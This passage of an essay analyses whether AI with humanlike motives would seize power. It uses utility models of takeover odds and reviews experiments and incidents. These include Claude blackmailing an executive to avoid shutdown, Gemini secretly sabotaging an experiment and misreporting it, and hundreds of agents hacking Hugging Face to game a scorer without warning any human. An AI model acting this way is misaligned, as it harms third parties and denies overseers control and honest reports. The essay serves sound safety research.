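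The other two-thirds of presidents made no serious attempt to stay, but this doesn't show that they no longer wanted power. When supporters of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed changing Brazil's constitution to give him a third consecutive term, he refused. He later ran again, as the constitution allowed, and returned to the presidency in 2023. Lula evidently still wanted the office, and he held back the first time because he respected the rule or judged that breaking it would be unwise. For an AI, this suggests relying on an internalised rule about how to gain power rather than on the hope that the AI will tire of having it.

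### How much one open-ended desire matters

A simple utility function shows what satiation can do. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that follows one takes a gamble if the average of the possible outcomes is higher than what it has. Suppose that an AI with resources *r* has the utility

u(r) = 1 − e^(−r)

The AI is 63% satisfied at r = 1, 95% at r = 3 and 99.995% at r = 10. If it already has 10, taking over the world can add at most about 0.005 percentage points. If failure would leave it with nothing, and so 0% satisfied, the AI will attempt a takeover only if its chance of failing is below about 1 in 22,000. No human conspirator has ever had odds that good, so this AI would be safe in almost any realistic situation.

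Now give it one more desire, which never runs out but is extremely weak:

u(r) = 1 − e^(−r) + 0.000001·r

At r = 10 the new term adds 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the AI's total satisfaction. People probably wouldn't notice this from the AI's everyday choices, but the term keeps growing with the size of the prize, as the table shows.

| Resources gained by takeover (r) | Utility of success | Chance of success needed |
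|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 1 million | 2 | 50% |
| 1 billion | about 1,001 | 0.1% |

For the largest prize, the AI will gamble on a chance of success as low as roughly one in a thousand. It would have refused almost any gamble before, but now it accepts a terrible one, even though almost all of its desires are still satiated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a real AI would be insatiable. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface for oxygen, but people on land don't hoard oxygen canisters. The same person may also want to improve the world, and could go on wanting that however much it had already improved, which would make them insatiable overall. The more desires an AI has, they argue,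 the more likely at least one is open-ended.

They add that satisfying a desire can take ever more resources even if its object is small. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend more and more on checking that the car was red and protecting it from anyone who might repaint it. This argument is weaker than the one about open-ended desires. An AI already 99.9% sure of its red car could gain at most another 0.1% from complete certainty, so it would not risk the car on a takeover with even a 1% chance of failing.

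An open-ended desire also need not make an AI reckless, and can have almost no effect on the risks it will take. The term in the example grows linearly, so the billionth unit of resources is worth as much as the eleventh. If it grew with the logarithm of *r* instead, as happiness seems to grow with income, gaining a billion units would add only about 0.00002 through the new term. The AI would still refuse the gamble unless its chance of failing was below about 1 in 16,000.

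The question for a humanlike AI is whether any human desire stays about equally strong as more of it is satisfied. The desire for personal wealth apparently doesn't. Concern for others is a better candidate, since many people agree on reflection that saving two thousand lives is twice as good as saving one thousand. Most of them don't feel twice as strongly about it, which may be part of what keeps them moderate. An AI that learned human benevolence and applied it more consistently than people do could be more willing to gamble than one that learned human greed.

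Carlsmith has two replies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The first is that an AI might not have many desires. It could care about a single thing, such as some version of the reward it received in training. That may be true of an alien AI, but a humanlike AI would presumably have many desires, as people do.

His second reply is that an AI's inhibitions and fear of failure can outweigh a little ambition, unless takeover would involve almost no effort or risk, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

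The example supports him when the prize is modest. With a prize of 1 million units, success is worth 2, which is only 1 more than the AI already has. An inhibition that took 1 off the value of any attempt would stop the AI even if it was certain to succeed. With a prize of 1 billion, the same inhibition would barely matter, because the AI would still act with about a 1 in 500 chance of success. Stopping it whatever its chances would take an inhibition of about 1,000. A very weak desire can amount to great ambition when the prize is large enough, and nobody knows how strong an inherited aversion to killing or enslaving people would be on this scale.

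Developers may be able to limit the scope of what an AI cares about. Carlsmith sees a commercial reason to build AIs that pursue results over several years, but not to build AIs that want to shape every galaxy for the rest of time. Most people have no ambition to do that. If a humanlike AI's concerns were mostly limited to the next few decades and the people it dealt with, the top rows of the table would describe it better than the bottom one.

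### When takeover costs almost nothing

Satiation restrains an agent by giving it something it doesn't want to lose, so it doesn't restrain an AI that has no risk of losing it. The fully satiated AI in the first example still gains 0.00005 by taking everything, and if success is certain, that gain is reason enough to do so unless some inhibition stops it.

A satisfied AI might also seize control to protect what it has. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such an AI will compare its chance of seizing control with its confidence that developers will keep giving it what it wants. If it is 95% sure they will, and otherwise expects to end up with nothing, it does better by taking over once its chance of success exceeds 95%. A more trustworthy developer could raise that threshold, but no developer can promise what a future government or owner will do. The AI would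 be in much the same position as a president who would retire if he could be sure of staying out of prison.

The essay also describes a risk in giving an AI what it wants. If 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation is for things that developers can easily provide and 10% is for power, providing those things leaves power as the only unwanted goal it still has to work for. Its other desires would still make it careful, because it could lose what it had been given if anyone caught it seeking power. The essay recommends satiation mainly for AIs that can't yet plausibly overpower people, and accepts that vastly more powerful ones would still be at high risk of taking control.

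Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could be disastrous for people even if its desires could be fully satisfied. Satisfying them might take the resources of an entire solar system, and the AI would start with the Earth. They have in mind an AI that cares nothing for us, but they compare it to humans, who have some sympathy for chimpanzees. Many people like chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, yet both species of chimpanzee are endangered because people also wanted timber and farmland. People could clear the forests without risk because the chimpanzees had no way to retaliate.

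## Experiments and incidents with language models

Researchers can test whether language models have picked up human motives by retraining them, examining their internal workings and giving them power over others in simulations. Most of these tests involve imaginary money and victims, but in July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into a real company's computers.

### How training on bad code can produce a villain

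In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. Afterwards, the model's output also included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, although insecure code has no obvious connection with either.

The persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in February 2026, explains this result by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to play a malicious character in every conversation. Suppose that the model at first treats an honest character as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that the malicious character is ten times as likely to add a flaw to any given program. Three examples are then enough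 to make the two characters equally likely. (These numbers are invented, and real training follows this logic only roughly.)

Models trained on the same insecure code did not turn malicious when the training examples included a user asking for it. This supports the explanation, because an honest character would also supply insecure code on request, so the examples no longer suggest malice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play. In a related experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to state that the United States had 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

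Researchers have also found traces of these characters inside the networks. A group at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the bad behaviour of a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious in this way. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Training had apparently strengthened a villainous character that the model had already learned from human text. This kind of evidence may be somewhat one-sided, because researchers may recognise patterns that come from human text more easily than patterns that later training creates.

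A model trained on human writing can behave like a person, but it can also behave like a machine that people have imagined, including a villainous one. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly have rewarded that goal. The history of human rulers is no guide to how a model would act if it imitated such a machine.

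### Blackmail and science fiction

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked as agents, able to take actions such as sending emails. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known test. Claude Opus 4 monitored email at a fictional company and learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to expose the affair unless he left it running, and models from other companies did much the same.

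*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) concludes that this behaviour, which resembles a human fear of death, arose mainly because later training had failed to prevent it, rather than because that training had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model acted as an agent in a tense situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the trained character restrained the model to some extent.

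The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of an AI. They trained it on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

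Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing the behaviour alone. In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues measured the average misconduct rate across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more such examples. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of this larger set did equally well, even though the AI in it faced no temptation and only advised users about their own moral dilemmas.

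### Choosing a better character than the average person's

These results support the pessimists on one point, that humanlike traits can make a model dangerous. Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect dangerous behaviour in models to come from human traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". They recommend that developers treat the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a model playing a humanlike character forced to do menial work might conclude that the character would want revenge.

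But the training text also describes people who hid refugees or gave away fortunes, and a developer can try to give an AI a character like theirs. Such an AI could be more honest than the average diplomat and more merciful than the average slaveholder. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text produced a better-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of harmful AIs produced a worse-behaved one.

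Human role models are not enough for training a safe AI, which should be comfortable with being switched off or altered and able to work with many copies of itself. Few characters in books have these traits, because no person has been in that position. Anthropic therefore wants to add new characters to the training text, and sees Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create one. An AI built this way would be safer because some of its motives differed from human ones, a possibility that the argument for inheriting human motives leaves out.

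Developers also can't easily tell whether they have really changed a model's character, because good results on one test may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from that test.

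### Whether the human character lasts

Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. One extreme view is that the network is an alien actor that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop playing it. The opposite view is that the network has no aims and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program.

There are possibilities in between. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. The user is misled either way, but in the second case neither character has lied. A model might pursue other aims the same way, by choosing whichever character serves them. Its overseers could then examine each character and find nothing wrong.

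In an experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a probability puzzle or with poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* words. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal odds. Post-training evidently left preferences that affect the text even when the assistant isn't speaking. The experiment doesn't show whether these are the assistant's preferences leaking into other characters' lines or preferences of the network itself.

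Steven Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to gradually remove a model's human character, and Tom Davidson of Forethought has raised a similar concern about agentic training, in which a model learns by carrying out long tasks. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, and programs have learned to play superhuman chess this way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah reply that when a network can already imitate people, it is easier for training to adapt one of its characters to the task. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

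Their impression, which they did not measure, was that their theory predicted behaviour no less well during 2025, despite the growth in post-training. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers. Reinforcement learning for success might produce this behaviour, but so might a good imitation of an unscrupulous businessman, so behaviour alone may not settle the question.

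### Models dividing money

In the dictator game, people give away about 28% of the money on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the game with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They worded the request to divide $10 in ten different ways and gave each version to each model ten times. They then varied the amount, the currency and the general instructions that come before a conversation.

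Most models usually split the money equally. When they split it unequally, they tended to give more, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen kept more for itself more often than the others did. Studies of earlier models, such as ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, also found that they tended to be fair.

The models had no use for the money, so they lost nothing by being generous. The fact that the money was imaginary doesn't alone explain why they differed from people, since Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people give about as much when they know the money is imaginary as when it is real. But those people knew what it was like to want money. A model may simply have learned that people approve of an equal split.

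Some of the results are hard to reconcile with a stable concern for others. Gemini gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. Instructions written for DeepSeek's assistant also made several other companies' models more generous. Claude and DeepSeek were much steadier and split the money equally in nearly every version of the experiment.

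Other results look more human. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness in models before they split a sum of $5 to $15 with another player. Models that reason before answering gave more when sad, as people do, while other models responded less consistently. Neither experiment let the models take money from the other player, an option that made List's students much less generous. Equal splits are therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to take.

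### Guards, managers and governments

Early studies of models in authority adapted famous experiments on people. In 2023, Aher and colleagues had GPT models play participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, and the simulated participants followed instructions to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, as Milgram's participants had. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) put one model in charge of another in a simulated prison. According to *PAVE* (2026), which reviews this work, models playing guards used abusive and dehumanising language without being told to do harm. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) adds that the personalities the researchers gave the guard and the prisoner also affected the amount of abuse.

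These studies share a weakness with Zimbardo's prison experiment, whose guards knew roughly what the researchers wanted. Language models are trained on many accounts of that experiment, nearly all of which describe cruel guards, so a model asked to play a guard may be repeating the cruelty in those accounts. Such cruelty would still matter if a company used the model in a real prison, but it doesn't show that authority changes a model's character.

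Later experiments used games whose outcomes are less familiar. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a public goods game. Each player can pay into a common fund that benefits everybody, so the group does best when all contribute, but each player gains by letting the others pay. The researchers then added private messages, managers who could punish, and elections.

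Qwen broke 13.3% of its promises. Grok cooperated only 16% of the time without a manager, but always cooperated once a manager could punish it. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably from the start. The models therefore differed much as the diplomats in New York did, and Grok changed as the worst offenders did once the city could punish them. A developer who saw only Grok's behaviour under a manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that Grok had internalised a norm of cooperation.

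When all the players came from the same family of models, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely. Similar models may keep voting the same way, so elections can stop working as a check even if the manager doesn't try to hold on to office and nobody rigs the vote.

Piedrahita and colleagues let models choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Models trained to reason at length chose the group without punishment and took advantage of the others. Byrnes would expect this, since such models have usually had more reinforcement learning. But they also differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

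Models also treat one another differently when resources run short. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which five agents could make their own rules, fine one another and expel members. Self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few to support everyone. In those conditions, agents expelled others or sacrificed themselves while expressing moral concern.

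Agents that started with savings were much less willing to expel anyone. This fits the idea that a secure AI would be gentler, because an agent with savings has less need to get rid of its neighbours. But a single sentence in the agents' instructions also greatly changed how readily they expelled or sacrificed members, so the result depends heavily on what the agents treat as appropriate in the situation.

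Simulated governments give models something closer to the power that worries pessimists. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) assigns models to run a treasury, a central bank or a parliament under communist, socialist or federal rules, and has a separate model score their misconduct. The simulation program adds no temptations of its own. It also stops any agent from forcing another to act, so the simulation can reveal corruption but not a seizure of power by force.

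By the spring of 2026, researchers had hardly tested how language models use unchecked power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports finding no earlier simulation with several models in which one agent had the right to take everything left in a shared pool, and introduces one. It also cites a comparison of models with people across twenty sets of behavioural data, in which even the best models matched the spread of human answers only modestly. Models' choices in these games are therefore an unreliable guide to what people would do, and vice versa.

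### Harming others to protect a goal

The blackmail test forces a choice between doing harm and losing a goal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied that choice in one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare many pairs of goals by importance and many pairs of harms by severity. The harms ranged from short delays to a hundred deaths. They then used these rankings to predict whether the model would commit a particular harm to protect a particular goal. The predictions roughly followed a simple rule:

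log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities in which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the odds that the model will commit some harm are 1:100. If a more important goal adds 3 to the log-odds, the odds rise about twentyfold, to 1:5. Under the rule, the same goal would also raise the odds of a much worse harm about twentyfold, from 1:10,000 to 1:500.

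Joe Carlsmith has suggested that inhibitions may work like filters. A person who will not kill for money, for example, doesn't become twenty times as likely to kill when the sum goes up. Under Jaipersaud and Creager's rule, the model has no such filter, and a sufficiently important goal outweighs any harm. But the rule explained only a little over half the variation in cases it had not been fitted to, so the model might still have firm limits on some acts.

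Two other findings affect how to interpret the blackmail tests. Setting the conflict in fiction made the model more likely to refuse, which fits poorly with the explanation that models blackmail people because they think they are in a story, although that explanation concerned Claude and the two tests used fiction differently. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox, it did harm less often, but mostly because it never got far enough to decide. A more capable model would presumably reach the decision more often, so a weak model's low rate of harm is not very reassuring.

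Models sometimes do harm for reasons that people would recognise as conscience. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in a fictional research project at an AI company. The team plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, including to say that it no longer consents. The agent running the experiments has objected that this is wrong, and the project leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post.

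Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and kept this secret in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it arranged for the experiment to have no effect, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked specific questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Most interference was open. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

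Gemini's motive looks human, since a laboratory assistant might sabotage an animal experiment for similar reasons. The incident is also an example of sympathy making an AI harder to control. Gemini was not seeking power, but it put its own moral judgement above that of the people in charge and hid what it had done.

The same models can also be too obedient. In another test, GPT-5.5 worked for Marcus, the fictional founder of a failing startup who had paid himself $35,000 before dividing the remaining money among investors. It sent the investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet at his request, but refused to forge board minutes. In a second run, it told a lawyer about the payment and warned the investors, even though Marcus had told it to stop. The model behaved differently in nearly the same situation, so a developer could not describe its character accurately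 from a single run.

Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, and they adjusted the sabotage test while running it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates do not rank the models fairly. They do show that a model can harm someone's work without having the alien goals described in older writing on AI risk. Fear of being shut down, loyalty and indignation are common in the training text.

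### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack a practice program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be attacked through the specified weakness.

Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. The agents soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them for not having found those answers in the intended way. About 700 of them joined an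 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to get round this check, which OpenAI was not running.

METR's investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and count the reasons the agents gave. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
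| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain useful computers or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out a task another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To get their practice program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. None of the reasons in the table is a wish to rule or hurt people. The agents took control of other people's computers because that might help them pass. Byrnes expects this kind of ruthlessness from training that rewards results. Students also cheat in exams, but very few would break into a company to find out how the examiner marks.

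The agents' excuses were more like the ones people make. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen passwords. When an agent asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email appears to be the one that had found the first passwords, so it refused to deceive a person but was willing to do something more harmful, breaking into a company's computers.

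No agent warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

### Copies acting together

The attack is the largest real example of copies of an AI cooperating against the wishes of the people running them. About 95% of the agents involved used a single unreleased OpenAI model, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined. One agent's refusal made no difference because hundreds of others were willing to take part.

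The agents also made sacrifices for one another. They shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and METR did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own run or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn from the result. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Carl Shulman had predicted in 2010 that groups of copies would contain members willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

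The agents that volunteered usually sacrificed little. They had either seen an answer they weren't supposed to see, and thought they had already lost their score, or had little working time left. Others were reluctant. One tried to delay its experiment by two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results would save hundreds. An AI with years of work ahead of it might be less willing to give them up.

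The copies also did not coordinate perfectly. They overwrote one another's work and argued about who was in charge, and one agent triggered an unwanted action by accidentally posting under another's name. Some then started signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, which would have been unnecessary if the copies could predict one another completely.

Being copies may not have been the main reason the agents cooperated. They all faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would help the rest, and people in that position often cooperate too. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, also took part. If different AIs cooperate this readily when they share a problem, running models from several companies may be a weaker safeguard than Carlsmith hopes.

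The investigators could not find out where the loyalty came from. They had six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and had agreed not to study how its training had produced the behaviour. There was far too much text for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which made errors and sometimes described the agents' deception too charitably. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that none of the unmarked removals affected its conclusions. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

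### Recognising a test, and holding power for longer

A model may behave differently if it identifies a situation as a possible test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation, which was more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

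A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently because of it. It may behave better than usual if it thinks its developer is watching, or worse if it thinks it is in a story about a dangerous AI, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude did. This problem applies only partly to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents knew they were being tested on hacking, but the company they attacked was real, and many of them knew it was off limits.

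None of these models has held power for long. A simulated guard has authority for one conversation, and an elected manager for a few rounds of a game. The agents in July ran for a few days, until most of them stopped at once on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. Some of the games included punishment, but *PAVE* notes that none of the earlier studies had introduced enforcement and then withdrawn it partway through to see whether the models kept obeying the rules. That test would help to distinguish an internalised norm from a fear of punishment.

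Long experience of power might also change which character a model plays. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can push a model away from its usual assistant character. Anthropic raises the possibility that a model is following a story like the TV series *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man gradually becomes a criminal. The assistant in such a story would be sincerely helpful at first, with no plan to change, so early tests would not reveal the problem.

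## Comparing a humanlike AI in control with a human ruler and an alien AI

Whether human motives in a powerful AI would be good news depends on who or what would otherwise be in control. A humanlike AI might rule much worse than an elected government, yet better than Stalin or an alien AI with no interest in people. Optimists usually compare it with the alien AI. But a person could also take over the world with the help of obedient AI systems, and some researchers think that might be worse than an AI takeover.

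### Why a human usurper might be worse

Tom Davidson made this case in his January 2025 essay on human takeover, which Forethought later republished. He first compared ordinary people with ordinary AIs. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and daily life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers can reward a model for being honest and helpful far more often than any parent could reward a child, and they can monitor its behavior and some of its thinking. Davidson found the models of the time nicer and more patient than people, and he expected future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

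But an average person wouldn't seize the world, and those who would are probably callous and self-obsessed. They may also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have these traits, because alien goals give it no reason to be cruel and developers will try not to train it to be. He also expects human rulers to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI would, for example in handling threats, though a ruler who listened to an AI's advice could avoid them.

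Davidson raises several points against his own view. Many ruthless people hurt others mainly to get something, so a dictator who already had the world and enormous wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone. Future AIs also may not be as nice as the assistants of early 2025. Developers increasingly train models on automatically scored tasks, which reward whatever makes a model productive. Davidson imagines an AI that wants to make progress minute by minute and hates running out of time. If it controlled the universe, it might do something with little value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this description quite well, since most of them mainly wanted to find out how a test was scored.

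The amount of training in kindness could also vary by industry. An AI counsellor would probably get a lot, but an AI that plans deliveries might get very little. Davidson suggests training software agents in a simulated company, where they deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes earn rewards for treating them well.

On LessWrong, where the essay first appeared, several readers objected that good behaviour in training is little evidence of a capable AI's values, since an AI with almost any goal would behave well until it could take over. One reader suspected that Claude was only playing a nice character. Another asked whether Claude would turn nasty if somebody tricked it into thinking it ruled the world. The first reader thought it probably wouldn't, and worried more about far more capable successors whose minds might be much stranger.

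Another reader thought Davidson was right if developers kept relying mostly on pretraining with a little training on preferences, but wrong if they used much more reinforcement learning that rewards results. When Davidson asked whether this affected how bad an AI takeover would be or only how likely it was, the reader said it affected both. For a humanlike AI, this is the same uncertainty as before, because Davidson's comparison favours the AI only if its good character survives later training.

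### What a takeover reveals about the usurper

An AI that seizes power is probably worse than the average AI, just as a human usurper is probably worse than the average person. Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that the goodness of people's values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AIs are better on average, at 1, but nobody knows much about what future AIs will want, so their spread is 2. Suppose also that anyone below −2 seizes power and nobody else does. The average among those below a cutoff *c* is

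μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average for the whole group, σ is its spread, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. For AIs, z is −1.5 and φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.94, so the average is 1 − 2 × 1.94, or about −2.9.

| | Share that seizes power | Average values of those who do |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (average 0, spread 1) | 2.3% | −2.4 |
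| AIs (average 1, spread 2) | 6.7% | −2.9 |
| AIs (average 1, spread 1) | 0.1% | −2.3 |

In the second row, AIs are better than people on average, but an AI that seizes power is worse than a human who does. This is because AIs vary more than people in that row. In the third row, where they vary only as much as people do, AIs hardly ever seize power, and those that do are about as bad as human usurpers.

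A humanlike AI probably belongs closer to the third row than an alien one does. Most people like friendship, games and pleasure, and we know roughly how much they vary, so an AI with motives inherited from people would be less likely to have goals nobody had thought of. This is an advantage even if the average human is unremarkable, although post-training could widen the range of possible motives again.

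Davidson doubts that takeover depends on whether an agent's values fall below a single cutoff. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its willingness to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's property and freedom. Its long-term goals matter less, because control of the world would be as useful to someone who wants to cure every disease as to someone who wants statues of himself. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values.

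Suppose the same shares of humans and AIs seize power as in the first two rows, but they do so because they have little respect for rules. Let *r* be the correlation between respect for rules and good values, which is 1 if the two always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. The average values of usurpers are then μ − r × σ × φ(z)/Φ(z).

| Correlation (r) | Human usurpers | AI usurpers |
|---|---|---|
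| 1 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.66 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI usurper is better than a human one if the correlation is below about 0.66, assuming that it is the same for humans and AIs, which it may not be. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) reports that psychologists find callousness, dishonesty, sadism and similar traits tend to occur in the same people. The correlation could therefore be fairly high for humans, which would make a human usurper worse.

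The correlation between obedience and kindness might be lower in an AI than in humans if developers train the two separately. But an AI that learned its motives from human writing may also have learned which traits go together. The model that turned malicious after training on insecure code is an example. A humanlike AI that had stopped respecting rules might likewise have stopped being kind. An alien AI's traits need not come in human combinations, so one that broke rules could have any values.

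Some readers thought human rule would be easier to recover from, because a human dictator can die, fall in love or change his mind, and his children may be nicer than he is. Davidson replied that somebody who had seized control of the world would ask a superintelligent AI how to make his power permanent. That AI might offer him immortality and better protection from assassins than any king has had, in which case nobody could force him to change his mind, though he still could.

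The bell curves also put every kind of bad value on one scale. An AI that wanted to cover the Earth with machinery and a man who enjoyed watching torture could both score −3, but people would fare very differently under them.

### What an alien AI would do with the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an alien superintelligence to kill everyone and then create nothing worth having. Some people in technology find this view narrow-minded and think smarter machines might deserve to replace us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that they would welcome a future full of strange minds, including artificial ones. But they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one might not want other happy creatures to exist. They argue that most possible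 minds don't value the existence of minds unlike their own, and that a superintelligence of that kind would use its head start to take every resource it could reach, leaving no room for any other civilisation.

Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns all life on Earth for fuel, does the same to young alien civilisations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human, and their dances satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training. The shows are very complex and no two are alike, but nobody watches them, not even the AI, which has taken itself apart to leave more resources for puppets.

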